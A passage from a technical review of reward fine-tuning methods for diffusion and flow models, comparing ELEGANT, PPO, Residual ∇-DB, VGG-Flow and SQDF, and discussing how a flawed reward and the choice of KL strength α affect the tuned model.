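ELEGANT also reached a similar reward with less divergence from the pretrained model. On fluorescent proteins, it reached a reward of 0.98 at a KL divergence of 32, while PPO reached 0.96 at 95. Two generated proteins differed by an average of 2.2 edits with ELEGANT, 2.0 with PPO and 2.4 before tuning. The lower divergence fits the linear example, in which random drift increases a policy gradient's divergence without raising the reward. When Uehara and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score, ELEGANT learned much faster per reward query than PPO, so the penalty did not cancel the efficiency of the gradients.

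### Targets that need only one step

Adjoint Matching and ELEGANT propagate the reward gradient through the entire sampling chain. Residual ∇-DB, VGG-Flow and SQDF avoid that computation by estimating the value gradient from a one-step prediction of the clean sample.

Residual ∇-DB comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to draw each object with a probability proportional to its reward. They do so by balancing the probability of every step against that of the reverse step, a condition called detailed balance. Let q be the ideal tuned model. Since it reweights each pretrained step by exp(v/α) and normalises,

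log q(x(t−1) | x(t)) − log p_pre(x(t−1) | x(t)) = ( v(x(t−1)) − v(x(t)) )/α.

Differentiating both sides with respect to x(t−1) removes v(x(t)), which acts as the normalising constant and is hard to compute:

∇log q − ∇log p_pre = ∇v(x(t−1))/α.

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, with the tuned model in place of q. "Residual" refers to subtracting the pretrained term, so that the model has to learn only the change.

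VGG-Flow uses regression to fit a flow model's velocity to the pretrained velocity plus a reward-guided shift. SQDF, by Kang and colleagues, treats the reward of the clean estimate as the long-run value of a denoising step, called a soft Q-function in reinforcement learning. It then differentiates that value through the step, as the pathwise estimator does. Lee and colleagues give a common formula that makes the targets of these methods easy to compare.

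| Method | Source of the value gradient | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | Finished sample, carried back through the pretrained chain | 1 at every step |
| VGG-Flow | Clean estimate from the current sample | (1 − t)² on the velocity shift |
| Residual ∇-DB | Clean estimate from the next sample | Share of the next sample's variance that is signal |
| SQDF | Clean estimate from the next sample | A discount factor, raised to the number of steps left |

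The weights on the clean estimates shrink the target at high noise, which changes the optimum. At t = 0.9, Adjoint Matching shifts the velocity by 9 times its estimate of ∇v/α, while VGG-Flow shifts it by 0.01 times its own estimate. At t = 0.1, the factors are 0.11 and 0.81. Even a perfectly trained VGG-Flow model would therefore not match the tilted distribution, because its early steps would be nearly unchanged and its late steps would be shifted more.

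Leaving the early steps alone probably helps preserve variety in image content but slows progress on rewards that depend on that content. The evidence on diversity is encouraging but limited. Nabla-GFlowNet, which trains with the Residual ∇-DB loss, roughly matched the diversity of penalised GRPO in the tests described earlier.

### A flawed reward and the choice of α

Even a method that reaches the tilted distribution exactly inherits every error in the reward. In the Gaussian example, the reward model might give x while people's true preference is x − x²/4, meaning they like a moderate amount of whatever x measures but dislike a lot of it. The expected true reward of N(m, 1) is m − (m² + 1)/4, which is −0.25 before tuning. At α = 0.5, the tilted distribution has m = 2 and a true reward of 0.75, the highest for any m. The true reward falls back to −0.25 at α = 0.25 and to −15.25 at α = 0.1.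 The proxy reward rises from 2 to 4 to 10 over the same three values of α, so it can't be used to decide where to stop.

A KL penalty strongly discourages strange pixel patterns, because the pretrained model almost never produces them, but it does less to prevent fine-tuning from exploiting reward errors on common kinds of images. Suppose 10% of the pretrained model's images have a reddish tint and the reward model scores them one point too high. At α = 0.5, tilting multiplies the odds of a tinted image by e², or about 7.4. The share of tinted images rises to 45%, with a KL divergence of only 0.4. Mixing pathwise and policy-gradient estimates, as the α-order estimator does, would not prevent this, because both optimize the same reward. GARDO's gated penalty goes further by comparing the proxy reward with other scores, but it misses any bias that they share.

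The right α also depends on the units of the reward. In the flow-model experiments described earlier, tuning on HPSv2.1 raised that score by about 0.1 and PickScore by about 1, so a penalty that suits one would be far too strong or too weak for the other. Choosing α requires human ratings or another outside check at several settings, and each setting needs a new training run. A developer could instead train once with a weak penalty and scale down the LoRA weights afterwards, but the scaled model would generally no longer sample from a tilted distribution.
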